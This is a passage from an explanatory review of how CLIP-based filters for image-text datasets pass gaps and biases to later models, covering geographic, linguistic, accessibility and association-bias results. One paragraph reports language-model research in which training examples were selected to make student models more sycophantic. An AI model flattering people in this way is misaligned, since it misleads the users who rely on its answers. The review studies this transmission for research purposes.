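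### Tuning a filter on ImageNet

Fang and colleagues tested this effect at a larger scale by giving a CLIP filter extra training on ImageNet. They then compared three successors on a pool of 1.28 billion pairs, one of which also trained on ImageNet directly:

| Test | Ordinary filter | Filter tuned on ImageNet | Ordinary filter, ImageNet added to the successor's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.4% | 67.8% | 75.7% |
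| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 54.7% | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions) | 51.1% | 53.6% | 50.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 51.0% | 53.6% | 51.2% |
| ImageNet-R (art, toys and other renditions) | 72.4% | 74.3% | 70.3% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to be difficult) | 25.7% | 28.4% | 27.2% |

Tuning the filter raised the successor's ImageNet accuracy by 5.4 points and improved every other test in the table. Training the successor directly on ImageNet raised its ImageNet accuracy much further but did little for drawings and made it worse on renditions. The filter could only select from varied web pictures, so it passed on its preference for ImageNet's subjects without the narrow style of ImageNet's photographs.

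The gain may not be due to ImageNet alone, because Fang and colleagues report the same ImageNet accuracy for their full tuning recipe, which also uses two collections of captioned photographs, MS COCO and Flickr30k. The experiment still shows that changing a filter's training can shift a later model in a chosen direction. If a filter's preference for ImageNet's subjects can pass to a later model, a preference for English captions or American houses could too, but that needs its own test.

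Fang and colleagues built their final filter by training a small CLIP model on 357 million pairs whose captions people had checked, then tuning it as described. The filter kept the top 15% of DataComp's largest pool. A model trained on the resulting dataset, DFN-2B, reached 81.4% on ImageNet, compared with 79.2% for one trained on DataComp-1B.

Fang and colleagues initialised this filter with the weights of OpenAI's CLIP, so its selections may reflect both the checked captions and what OpenAI's model had learned. Starting from those weights added only 0.4 points to the successor's ImageNet accuracy and 1.2 to its average over the 38 tasks. A version of the filter that used none of OpenAI's models, and fewer checked captions, still led to 80.5% accuracy on ImageNet at the largest scale.

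Builders can replace OpenAI's CLIP with a filter trained on public data without losing accuracy on ImageNet. One such filter was trained on two Conceptual Captions sets and 15 million Shutterstock pairs. A model trained on the data it selected from the pool of 1.28 billion pairs scored 59.1%, compared with 57.8% when OpenAI's CLIP did the filtering. But the new filter will have its own preferences, which come partly from the people who write captions for stock photographs.

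### Whether selection is a form of distillation

Fang and colleagues argue that their filters don't distil their knowledge into successors, because the successors outperform the filters. That performance is good evidence that the successors learn a great deal from the pairs themselves, but a successor could outperform its filter overall and still acquire some of the filter's preferences.

One result suggests that a filter passes on more than cleaner data. Adding the 357 million checked pairs already used to train the filter to the successor's training set changed its ImageNet accuracy from 81.4% to 81.3% and its average from 66.9% to 67.0%. The successor may have already learned most of what those pairs contained by training on the filter's selections, or 357 million pairs may have made little difference among about two billion others.

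Udandarao, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024), in *Active Data Curation Effectively Distills Large-Scale Multimodal Models*, argue that selecting data is distillation. Their method chooses pairs throughout training with the help of a reference model, which plays the part of the filter. In its simplest form, the chance of choosing a pair $x$ is proportional to $p(x)$, the probability that the reference model gives to the pair's own text out of all the texts in the batch. If $q(x)$ is the student's probability for that text, its loss on the pair is $-\log q(x)$. The expected loss is therefore proportional to the first expression below, while ordinary distillation minimises the second, which adds up over every text $j$ in the batch:

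$$-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x)\qquad\qquad-\sum_x\sum_j p_j(x)\log q_j(x)$$

Selection keeps only the part of the distillation loss for the text that came with the picture. Udandarao and colleagues call this implicit distillation. In their experiments, a version that also favours pairs on which the student still has a high loss worked better than ordinary distillation. They suggest selection helps because the web's text and the reference model contain different errors, so a pair supported by both is more likely to be correct.

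Their derivation doesn't fully apply to LAION or DataComp, whose builders filtered once, before training, with a fixed cut-off. A cut-off replaces the graded probability $p(x)$ with a yes or no, which carries less of the filter's knowledge but is still enough to pass on gaps in it. For example, a filter that can't match "lautta", the Finnish word for "ferry", to pictures of ferries can remove the captions from which the next model would have learned the word, although it can't teach that model a wrong one.

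Research on language models shows that selection can also strengthen a trait that no single example displays. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) aims to explain how datasets transmit signals that are invisible in individual examples. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a technique from this work, logit-linear selection. It starts with existing preference data, in which each example has a better and a worse answer to a question. A teacher model receives an instruction, such as to be extremely sycophantic, and the technique keeps the examples that best fit how the instruction shifts the model's outputs.

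Student models trained on the selected examples became more sycophantic than those trained on a random subset, even when the student and teacher were different models. The comparison with a random subset makes this a proper test of inheritance. But the researchers chose the examples to produce the trait, and used them to fine-tune language models that were already trained. An image filter not designed to promote a trait might have a much weaker effect.

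### When the filter is older than the pictures

OpenAI's CLIP learned from data collected up to 2020, while DataComp's pool runs to 2022. Age is a useful trait to study because anything that first appeared after 2020 was missing from the filter's training data. In *TiC-CLIP*, Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) found when each of 12.7 billion pairs in the pool first appeared in Common Crawl. They used the dates to build a retrieval test for each year, in which a model matches images with their texts.

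OpenAI's models scored about 8% lower on the tests from 2021 and 2022 than more recently trained open models. The gap was wider for captions that mentioned Covid and small for photographs from Flickr. On a test made from ImageNet's classes, the gap was about 1%, though larger for motor vehicles. ImageNet's own test pictures are even older, and on standard variations of that test OpenAI's models seemed slightly more robust than the open ones.

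Garg and colleagues then examined filtering with CLIP. DataComp's best filter, which combines CLIP's match score with likeness to ImageNet photographs, kept a larger share of old pairs than of new ones. A basic filter that checks only language, text length and image size showed no such preference. Better alt text on older pages could explain part of the difference, but the pattern is what one would expect from a filter whose training ended in 2020.

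The evidence that successors inherit this weakness is less consistent. Garg and colleagues report that, among models trained on all the years together, those using the best filter's selection did 6% better on standard tests than those using the basic filter's, but more than 5% worse on the dated retrieval tests. Among models trained one year at a time and tested on their latest training year, however, those using the best filter did better, averaging 68.5% compared with 55.5% for the basic filter. The difference in training would hardly explain such a large reversal, which the paper doesn't discuss.

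Other results in the same paper suggest that any inheritance is partial. The open models that did well on recent pictures had mostly trained on LAION and DataComp sets, which OpenAI's CLIP had filtered. Enough recent image-caption pairs evidently passed the filter for these models to outperform CLIP on such pictures. A caption like "woman wearing a face mask on a train" contains no word that was new in 2020, so an old filter can pass it and a later model can learn what such scenes look like. The filter is more likely to reject captions built around a new name, such as Covid-19 or the game Wordle.

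Selection by score can also make almost no difference. Garg and colleagues trained models year by year on captioned Flickr photographs, each time keeping the highest-scoring half of the old pairs, the lowest-scoring half or a random half. Across the three methods, ImageNet accuracy varied by less than 0.2% and retrieval by less than 0.5%. The captions had already passed a check for natural language, so there may have been few bad ones left to filter out.

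### A model that filters its own training data

A developer can avoid an outdated filter by having the model that is in training do the filtering. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, published in June 2026, describes a method of this kind called Self-Filtering. It needs no earlier model and no special set of good captions:

1. Train a new CLIP model on the whole unfiltered pool, for about as many examples as the pool contains.
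2. Use the model to score every pair in the pool, and select the top 30%.
3. Add a second copy of the selected pairs to the whole pool, and draw a new training set of the original size from the result.
4. Continue training the same model on the new set, then return to step 2.

The main danger is that the model keeps selecting easy examples. Early in training, it may score a correct but unusual caption such as "Ro-ro vessel abeam of the breakwater" as low as a file name, because it has learned neither. If it trained only on the 30% of captions it scored highest, it would drop that caption, never learn its words and keep giving similar captions low scores.

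Match scores seem to favour easy examples. *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (2026) reports that, among AI-made images of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, those with high match scores were consistently closer to the typical examples of each kind than to the varied ones. The result held for all three image models the researchers used to measure closeness. The effect on web photographs, rather than AI-made images, could be larger or smaller.

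Mixing the selection with the whole pool, in step 3, is meant to prevent this. A pair with a low score stays in the pool at its ordinary weight, and the model can select it in a later round once it has learned more. Mixing also limits how far the odds between groups can shift. A group with pass rate $p$ now has a weight of $1+p$, its ordinary copy plus a second copy of the pairs that passed, so the odds change by

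$$\frac{1+p_A}{1+p_B}$$

With the pass rates that Hong and colleagues measured, the shift towards English falls from a factor of 2.4 to 1.23, and the shift towards male faces from 1.15 to 1.03. The shift can grow from round to round if the groups' pass rates move further apart. But it can't exceed a factor of 2, even if every pair from one group passes and none from the other does, because each new mixture includes the whole pool.

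The researchers tested the method on 11.5 million pairs from DataComp's smallest pool, training for eight rounds. They trained each model three times, and the table shows the mean with one standard deviation. Accuracy is low throughout because the pool is small.

| Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 9.0% ± 0.1 | 19.0% ± 1.1 |
| Top 30% by OpenAI's CLIP, alone | 7.3% ± 0.2 | 17.3% ± 0.9 |
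| Whole pool mixed with that top 30% | 9.8% ± 0.0 | 19.6% ± 1.1 |
| Self-Filtering | 9.6% ± 0.1 | 19.2% ± 1.1 |
| Final Self-Filtering mixture, used from the start | 9.9% ± 0.1 | 19.7% ± 0.9 |

On ImageNet, Self-Filtering clearly beat training on the whole pool, and its final mixture did as well as the one chosen with OpenAI's much more extensively trained model. The differences in the average over 38 tasks are small enough to be due to chance, except perhaps for the low result from filtered pairs alone. Mixing helped no matter which model chose the pairs. In a related experiment, filtered pairs alone gave the best results early in training, but the mixture later did better.

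A second experiment left out the mixing and used a new model for each round. The first model trained on the whole pool, and each later one trained from scratch on the 30% that its predecessor had scored highest. Their averages over the 38 tasks were 13.5%, 14.6%, 15.4% and 15.6%, the last of which is close to the 15.8% from filtering with OpenAI's CLIP. Repeated filtering like this could make a skew grow, but the researchers measured only performance, not which languages or people each round removed. The process was also a poor use of computing time, since a single model trained on the whole pool for the same total time averaged 18.4%.

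The successive improvements seem to contradict Fang and colleagues' finding that better models don't make better filters. The Self-Filtering researchers note that they compared versions of one model from a single training run, while Fang and colleagues compared models trained separately on different data. Both results fit the idea that a filter's training data matters more than its accuracy.

Self-Filtering does not use OpenAI's CLIP, but the new model still gets its preferences from the pool. If most of the pool's usable captions are in English, the model will probably learn English first and then select more of it. The researchers acknowledge that the method tends to pick examples that confirm what the model has already learned, and they expect mixing to reduce this problem but not fully solve it.

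## Gaps in what the trained models recognise

A filter can raise a model's average accuracy and still leave it worse at recognising particular places, objects or languages. ImageNet is a poor test for this because most of its photographs come from a few Western countries. *GeoDE* (2023) presents a test with photographs of 40 kinds of everyday object from six world regions. CLIP averaged 82.8% accuracy on it, but scored only 54.1% on medicine and 37.3% on dustbins. It scored over 7 points higher on photographs from Europe than on those from Africa.

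Other tests cover household goods, landmarks and languages:

| Test | Pictures | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 38,479 photographs of household items in 63 countries, with each household's monthly income | Name the item |
| GeoDE | 61,940 photographs of everyday objects | Name the object |
| Google Landmarks (a varied subset) | 1,542 photographs of 884 landmarks in 84 countries | Name the landmark |
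| Crossmodal-3600 | 3,600 photographs with captions in 36 languages | Match pictures with captions |

Scores from different papers aren't always comparable. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), for example, counts CLIP as correct on Dollar Street if the right item is among its top five guesses. A low score also doesn't show whether a filter caused it.

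### Filtered and unfiltered English pairs

At Google DeepMind, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered pairs at a very large scale. They collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, removing only harmful images and personal information, and made three training sets of 5 billion pairs each:

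- a random sample of the English pairs
- English pairs selected with OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14
- pairs selected by a classifier, which they had trained on their own multilingual web data to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones.

They trained the same architecture on each set and tested it at several points, up to 30 billion training examples. By then each model had gone through its set about six times. These are the accuracies at the end:

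| Test | Random English | Selected by CLIP | Selected by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.7% | 76.1% | 73.6% |
| Average of 15 Western-oriented tests | 76.8% | 77.9% | 76.6% |
| Dollar Street, naming items | 50.6% | 48.6% | 52.9% |
| GeoDE, naming objects | 93.8% | 92.8% | 92.5% |
| Naming landmarks | 55.8% | 53.6% | 29.8% |
| Dollar Street, finding the country | 27.5% | 17.2% | 12.2% |
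| GeoDE, finding the country | 31.2% | 21.8% | 13.2% |
| GeoDE, finding the region | 44.2% | 36.3% | 28.7% |
| Average of the six cultural tests | 50.5% | 45.0% | 38.2% |

Filtering with CLIP gained 1.1 points on the Western-oriented tests and lost 5.5 on the cultural ones. About five-sixths of that loss comes from the three tests of location. For these, the researchers gave a simple classifier the image encoder's representations of ten photographs from each place and had it predict where other photographs were taken. The tests measure whether the encoder captures regional detail, such as what distinguishes a kitchen in Nigeria from one in Peru. A model can lack that detail and still name the stove in both kitchens. The loss matters for describing a festival or a local dish, but someone worried about privacy might prefer a model that can't tell where a photograph was taken.

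The losses in naming things are much smaller, at 1 to 2 points per test, and the results have no error bars. The loss on landmarks is the least certain, because the CLIP-filtered model was ahead at every test point except the last. On GeoDE's objects, it was behind at every test point.

On Dollar Street, filtering with CLIP lowered accuracy more for the richest group of households (from 65.7% to 62.2%) than for the poorest (from 33.0% to 32.1%), so the gap between them narrowed slightly. On GeoDE, the error rate rose by 0.6 points for Africa and by 0.8 to 1.4 points for the other regions. The filter seems to have made the model a little worse at recognising everyday objects everywhere. Perhaps captions for photographs of ordinary rooms tend to score badly, regardless of where the rooms are.

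The model trained on the classifier's selection was the best of the three at naming household items and by far the worst at naming landmarks. This may be because a classifier trained to judge whether a text fits a picture rejects texts that give only a name. Wang and colleagues don't state whether this set was limited to English, so language may explain part of the difference. Still, the three sets were the same size and came from the same pairs, and the models were trained identically, so the differences in what they fail to recognise are good evidence that models inherit gaps from the filters.

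### How much is due to language

Because the random sample was also in English, the comparison with the CLIP-filtered set leaves out any harm from dropping other languages. Wang and colleagues also trained models of the same size on pairs in all languages, and reported their results on two of the tests after 33 billion examples. Putting these beside the English models gives a rough estimate of the effect of language:

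| Training set | ImageNet | Dollar Street, finding the country |
|---|---|---|
| All languages, 1 billion pairs | 67.9% | 35.9% |
| All languages, 10 billion pairs | 69.1% | 36.1% |
| Random English, 5 billion pairs | 75.7% | 27.5% |
| English selected by CLIP, 5 billion pairs | 76.1% | 17.2% |

After training this long, a model trained on 5 billion pairs in all languages would probably have scored about 36% on location. Restricting the data to English then lowered that by roughly 9 points, and selecting by match score lowered it by another 10. On ImageNet, restricting the data to English raised the score by about 7 points, and selecting by match score added only 0.4.

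This division is approximate because the training lengths differ slightly and it relies on one location test. It also treats the language rule and the match score as separate steps, but applying CLIP to a multilingual pool has some of both effects, because CLIP gives low scores to most captions that aren't in English.

### What filtering saves

The best argument for filtering is that it gives higher average accuracy for the same amount of computation. After 5 billion examples, the CLIP-filtered model averaged 76.2% on the Western-oriented tests. The model trained on random English pairs needed between 20 and 30 billion examples to do as well, at least four times as many.

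Filtering even helped on some cultural tests when training was short. After 1 billion examples, the CLIP-filtered model named 38.9% of the landmarks, compared with 34.5% for the random English model, and was 2 points better on items from the poorest homes. For a developer with a small budget, skipping the filtering would have produced a worse model for nearly everyone.

With more training, CLIP filtering's advantage on the Western-oriented tests shrank from 3.4 points after 1 billion examples to 1.1 after 30 billion, while its disadvantage on the cultural tests grew from 0.8 points to 5.5. After 30 billion examples, the filtered model was slightly worse on the cultural tests than the random English model had been after 5 billion. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) argues more generally that the best filter depends on how much computing power a developer has, because a small, clean set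 becomes less useful each time the model trains on it.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the filter's bias remains significant even at 100 billion examples, but in their filtering experiment they trained on sets of a fixed size for at most 30 billion examples. The experiment shows that repeating the same filtered pairs doesn't close the gap. Training on a much larger filtered set might do better, because it would contain more of the rare pairs that CLIP accepts.

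### More data without a filter

Most of the same study concerns unfiltered data. Increasing the dataset from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs, with the same amount of training, made no significant difference on the Western-oriented tests, but it raised the mid-sized model's accuracy on Dollar Street's location test from 35.9% to 41.7%. The gains were largest for rare things, presumably because the larger dataset contains ten times as many examples of them.

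An English-only filter would have removed all captions in languages such as Telugu, which has tens of millions of speakers in India but accounts for 0.036% of the web pages in the collection. The study's largest model picked the right Telugu caption for a picture 3.6% of the time after training on 1 billion pairs, 26.9% after 10 billion and 34.7% after 100 billion. The researchers then increased the share of seven scarce languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Maori, to 1% each. The mid-sized model's average error fell from 75.0% to 70.1% in those languages and rose by only 0.3 points in the others.

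The images paired with non-English captions matter too. According to *WAON* (2025), which presents a large Japanese dataset, further training on pairs collected from Japanese sources improved a model's understanding of Japanese culture, while training on English captions translated into Japanese made it worse. The paper also suggests, but did not measure, that a multilingual version of CLIP used as a filter may underrate pairs specific to Japanese culture. Basu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the number of pairs from a country and their variety.

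More training data did little to improve fairness. When Wang and colleagues gave their models random ImageNet pictures and the labels "Male" and "Female", the models matched the pictures to "Male" about 85% of the time, whether they were trained on 10 billion or 100 billion image-text pairs. The larger set also didn't weaken the models' tendency to link occupations such as secretary or manager with gender.

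The evidence is mixed for the researchers' claim that more data reduced differences in accuracy between groups. As the data grew from 1 billion to 100 billion pairs, the income gap on Dollar Street fell from 32.5 to 29.0 points in the smallest model, rose slightly in the mid-sized one and hardly changed in the largest. The gap between regions on GeoDE narrowed by less than a point in all three.

An unbiased model would choose each gender label for half of the random pictures. The model trained on random English pairs was 31 points away from an even split, the CLIP-filtered model 14 and the classifier's successor 36. The CLIP-filtered model was closest to even at every test point, which is unexpected because Hong and colleagues found that filtering with CLIP reduces the share of female faces. Its distance from even varied between 11 and 27 points during training, so the exact size of the improvement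 means little. But the share of women in a dataset doesn't determine how often a model trained on it chooses the label "male".

### English only or the whole web

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested the language rule by itself. Their filter keeps a pair if its caption is in English, regardless of how well the caption matches the picture. They trained models on English pairs, on pairs in all languages, and on the same multilingual pairs with the non-English captions machine-translated into English. They trained each model on 10 billion examples and repeated each run three times.

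| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming landmarks | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Dollar Street, naming items | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| GeoDE, naming objects | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| GeoDE, finding the country | 16.4% | 26.3% | 26.2% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Choosing the caption for a photograph (COCO) | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |

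The English-only model tended to mistake foreign landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries. It identified the Milad Tower in Iran as Toronto's CN Tower, and São Paulo's cathedral as the Notre-Dame Basilica in Montreal. Models trained on pairs in all languages got both right.

Translation accounts for much of the improvement in naming things. Without it, the gains on household items and everyday objects are within the margin of error. The tests use English names, so a model that learned about a landmark from Persian captions may recognise the building but not its English name. Translation made almost no difference to identifying the country, because that test uses only the image encoder. The models apparently learned what places look like from the additional pictures and the English words from the translated captions.

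The language rule also widened the gap in recognition between items from rich and poor households. The English-only model named 29.9% of items from homes with a monthly income below $200 and 62.4% of those from the richest group, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated global data, the gap was 27.4 points. In the later DeepMind experiment, selecting English pairs by match score did not widen the gap, which suggests that dropping other languages disadvantages poor households more than selecting by match score does.

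A test can include many countries and still fail to detect these differences. On Crossmodal-3600, the three kinds of model did about equally well when the captions were in English or translated into it. The test's pictures come from places where people speak 36 languages, but many look like tourists' photographs, and 12 of the 100 from the Arab world show cars. English-speaking web users would have posted plenty of similar pictures.

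Pouget and colleagues also tried to combine the benefits of both kinds of data. They trained a model on translated global pairs, then switched to English pairs for the last sixth of training. It matched the English-only model on ImageNet, at 70.3%, and was 2 points better on landmarks, at 45.9%. But the switch to English removed well over half of the landmark advantage from global training. Mixing the two kinds of data throughout training, with the same emphasis on global pairs, gave 49.7% on landmarks and 68.9% on ImageNet.

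The researchers conclude that models trained first on English still lag on cultural tests after tuning on global data. Their landmark results only partly support this. A model that switched to global pairs for the last sixth of its training reached 46.2%, but one that switched for the last third reached 49.2%, about the same as training on global pairs throughout. Later training on global pairs can therefore close the gap, at least for landmarks, though ImageNet accuracy then falls to about 68%.

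An appendix adds a quality filter, which used match scores from an internal Google model trained on global data to remove about 60% of the pairs. Among the remaining pairs, the translated global set still gave better results than the English one on landmarks (30.7% against 28.2%) and household items (48.3% against 46.1%), but slightly worse results on ImageNet (66.3% against 67.0%). Keeping other languages therefore helps models recognise landmarks and household items even when a developer also filters for quality.

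The appendix doesn't isolate the quality filter's effect, because it includes no unfiltered model trained on the same amount of data. Both models scored nearly 16 points or more below the main experiment's unfiltered models on landmarks, but less than 4 points below them on ImageNet. The DeepMind classifier, which also learned from multilingual data, had a similar effect. However, the larger drop on landmarks could equally result from training on only 1 billion pairs, since landmarks are rarer than ImageNet's classes.

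### Photographs taken by blind people

Blind people take photographs so that an app can identify what is in them. In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023) tested 25 CLIP models trained on data from OpenAI, LAION and DataComp. They tested the models on two collections of pictures taken by blind and low-vision people and two collections of web photographs. The models were on average 15 percentage points less accurate on the blind and low-vision users' pictures. The gap ranged from 6.7 points for the best model to 22.8 for the worst.

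Some of the gap is due to photo quality. In ORBIT, a collection of phone videos by 67 blind and low-vision users, bad lighting lowered the chance of a correct answer by 23 points on average and blur by 11. The models were also 7 points less accurate when the text gave an object's material ("plastic cup") than when it gave its colour ("yellow mug"), though blind people often describe objects by how they feel to the touch. Captions in LAION-400M, LAION-2B and DataComp-1B mention colours about four times as often as materials.

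The objects themselves were another difficulty. The models had to choose the right name from 20 for each picture:

| Objects | Accuracy, object alone | Accuracy, object among others |
|---|---|---|
| Common objects, such as keys | 58.9% | 50.9% |
| Assistive objects, such as dog leads and canes | 41.8% | 25.8% |
| Objects that only blind people use, such as Braille displays | 36.5% | 22.6% |

Much of the problem seems to be that CLIP fails to match the objects to their names. When Massiceti and colleagues replaced the names with five example photographs of each object, accuracy rose to 86.2% for assistive objects and 88.3% for common ones. This method uses only the image encoder, which evidently distinguishes a Braille note-taker from a television remote. In cluttered scenes, however, accuracy was still nearly 15 percentage points lower for assistive objects than for common ones.

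A shortage of captions that name assistive objects would explain this. The researchers searched the captions of the same three datasets for 222 terms for assistive objects and 312 for common ones. On average, a term for a common object appeared about 16 to 17 times as often as one for an assistive object.

That ratio probably understates how rare the specialised objects are. In LAION-400M, 17,620 of the 18,326 matches for assistive objects (96%) were for glasses, a group whose search terms included "frame" and "glass". Guide canes had 21 matches, Braille devices 4 and liquid-level sensors, which beep when a cup is full, only 1. The search probably counted each distinct phrase once rather than counting every matching caption, since "car" and "vehicle" have just 22,867 matches in 400 million captions. The ratio also depends on the choice of terms, because a list with many unusual names for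 a hearing aid will have a low average.

The weakness carried over to systems built with CLIP. OWL-ViT, which locates objects in pictures, found six of ten common objects in all nine photographs of each, but did so for only three of ten assistive objects. DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, drew the requested object in 74 of 80 pictures when the object was common and in 18 of 80 when it was assistive. It drew a walking stick instead of a guide cane, and books or rivers instead of the Victor Reader Stream, a device that plays talking books. Current generators are far more capable, so these failures are better evidence of how a gap in CLIP can spread than of what generators get wrong today.

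None of this shows that filtering caused the shortage. Massiceti and colleagues counted terms only in datasets that CLIP had already filtered, and guide canes may be just as rare in the unfiltered pool. Their 25 models do include some that Gadre and colleagues trained on CommonPool with and without filtering by match score. For each model, the researchers estimated how many points less accurate it was on objects that only blind people use, after allowing for differences in picture quality:

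| Pool | Shortfall without filtering | Shortfall with CLIP filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8 million pairs | 12.4 points | 20.4 points |
| 128 million pairs | 41.5 points | 57.6 points |
| 1.28 billion pairs | 35.2 points | 31.9 points |

Models trained on filtered data had a larger shortfall in the two smaller pools and a slightly smaller one in the largest, which is the closest to the datasets that developers use. Because filtering improves accuracy on common objects, the shortfall can grow even if accuracy on assistive objects such as canes stays the same. With one model for each combination, the results don't establish an effect in either direction. Counting the captions that mention canes and Braille displays in CommonPool before and after filtering would at least show whether filtering by match score removes them.

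## Stereotyped associations in the trained models

A model that recognises household objects equally well everywhere can still link some groups of people with crime or unpleasantness more than others. Researchers call this bias, but they use the same word for two other things, and a training set can do well on one and badly on another:

| Kind of bias | What researchers measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
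| Association bias | How close a group is to certain words or traits | Pictures of men match "captain" better than pictures of women do |
| Unequal error rates | How often the model is wrong about each group | The model recognises a ferry officer's uniform on 90% of men and 75% of women |
| Reliance on misleading cues | How far accuracy falls when the background or another cue points the wrong way | The model takes a ferry in a yard full of lorries for a lorry |

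The gaps between rich and poor households on Dollar Street are an example of unequal error rates. Most of the evidence on the other two kinds comes from surveys of published models, which differ in other ways besides their training data.

### The embedding association test

The usual measure of association bias is the embedding association test, which researchers adapted from a psychological test of human associations. It takes two sets of targets, $X$ and $Y$, such as pictures of flowers and of insects, and two sets of attributes, $A$ and $B$, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. For each target $w$, the first step is to calculate how much closer it is to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones:

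$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The test score $d$ is the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation over all the targets:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

Here is an example with four pictures and invented similarities:

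| Picture | Average similarity to pleasant words | Average similarity to unpleasant words | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Tulip | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Wasp | 0.19 | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| Beetle | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

The flowers average 0.05 and the insects 0.01. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.029, so $d$ is 0.04 / 0.029, or about 1.4. With groups of equal size, $d$ can't exceed 2.

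If every value of $s$ were a tenth as large, $d$ would still be 1.4, so the score measures how cleanly a model separates two groups rather than the size of the difference in their similarities. A model with less noisy embeddings could score higher even if that difference were no larger.

### Which training sets go with stronger associations

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 of these tests on 131 CLIP models in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*. For the attributes, they used the 25 most pleasant and 25 most unpleasant items from collections of words and pictures that people had rated. The pleasant pictures include dogs, lakes and rainbows, and the unpleasant ones include fires and dead bodies. They represented the groups with pictures in some tests and with names or words in others.

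In the table, the first group in each pair is the one people tend to associate with pleasant things, so a positive score means the model shows the same tendency.

| Groups | Number of tests | Average $d$ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 4 | 1.34 | 0.45 |
| Musical instruments and weapons | 4 | 1.49 | 0.39 |
| European Americans and African Americans | 8 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
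| Women and men | 6 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Young and old people | 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 |

The scores for people are much lower and less consistent than those for flowers and weapons. The models tended to place older people closer to pleasant things in pictures, but younger people closer in text. The tests also cover only pleasantness, so a model could score zero on the gender tests and still link women with nursing and men with engineering.

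Ghate and colleagues then used regression to estimate how the scores depend on a model's training data, architecture and size. Only the training data had a clear effect. The table gives the estimated difference in $d$ between each family of training sets and CC12M, the baseline:

| Training data | How the builders chose the pairs | Difference from CC12M | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFN | A network trained for filtering | 0.608 | 0.380 to 0.835 |
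| CommonPool | No filter, or one of several | 0.399 | 0.191 to 0.608 |
| DataComp | OpenAI's CLIP, with other rules | 0.360 | 0.149 to 0.571 |
| OpenAI's set | Search queries | 0.351 | 0.161 to 0.541 |
| LAION | OpenAI's CLIP | 0.333 | 0.125 to 0.541 |
| MetaCLIP | Matching texts to a list of terms | 0.314 | 0.096 to 0.532 |

Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering for performance tends to go with more bias, and that filtering with neural networks increases the bias further. The high figure for DFN fits this, but the other rows don't. LAION's builders used a filter model and MetaCLIP's didn't, yet the two datasets have almost the same estimate. CommonPool, which DataComp's builders filtered to make DataComp, has a slightly higher estimate than DataComp.

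Even that last comparison is imperfect, because the CommonPool family includes models trained on filtered data. For example, the name of LAION's *CLIP-ViT-L-14-CommonPool.XL.clip-s13B-b90K* indicates that CLIP was used to select its training data. Splitting this family by filter would test inheritance much better and require no new training.

CC12M is also an unusual baseline because its builders replaced people's names in the captions with a generic label, and many of the tests use names to represent men, women, racial groups or ages. A model can't learn many associations with a name that rarely appears in its training data, so a low score may partly reflect the missing names.

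The regression's intervals are probably too narrow as well, because it adjusts for differences between tests but otherwise treats the 26 scores from one model as independent. It also doesn't account for how long each model trained.

### Whether the DFN result is about people

If the regression's adjustments are sound, at least some of DFN's scores on the social tests must be higher than DataComp's. Ghate and colleagues report no separate regression for these tests in the main text or the appendix, and eight of the 26 tests in the average concern flowers, insects, instruments and weapons rather than people. DFN's overall estimate is about 0.25 higher than DataComp's. For those eight tests alone to raise the average by that much, their scores would have to rise by about 0.8 each. Models already average about 1.4 on them, and the maximum is 2, which leaves room for an average rise of only about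 0.6.

A higher social score doesn't always mean more prejudice. On the gender tests, it means the model associates women more closely with pleasant things. On the age tests with pictures, where the average score is negative, a small increase would narrow the gap between the two groups. On the race tests, an increase would usually mean stronger prejudice against African Americans. The combined estimate doesn't show which of these changes happened.

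The paper does separate social from non-human tests when it compares the scores with accuracy on 35 standard tasks. On every non-human test, such as whether models associate flowers with pleasantness, more accurate models had stronger associations (correlations of 0.44 to 0.82). The social tests showed no consistent pattern: one correlation for race was positive (0.35), two for gender were negative (−0.51 and −0.27), and most of the rest were not statistically significant.

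The Google DeepMind experiment compared filtered and unfiltered data from the same pool. Its result also differed from DFN's, since the CLIP-filtered model chose between "male" and "female" more evenly.

### Curated data and misleading cues

Sarridis and colleagues viewed curated data much more favourably. Besides the car test, they used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and asked each model whether the person had blonde hair. Most blonde people in CelebA are women, so a model that relies on gender will do badly on blonde men. Both tests use worst-group accuracy.

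Among training sets of about 2 billion pairs, models trained on the curated set DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% on the cars. Those trained on a set labelled CommonCrawl-2.5B, which Sarridis and colleagues call unfiltered, averaged 54.1%. They attribute the 25-point gap to curation alone, but this comparison has two problems.

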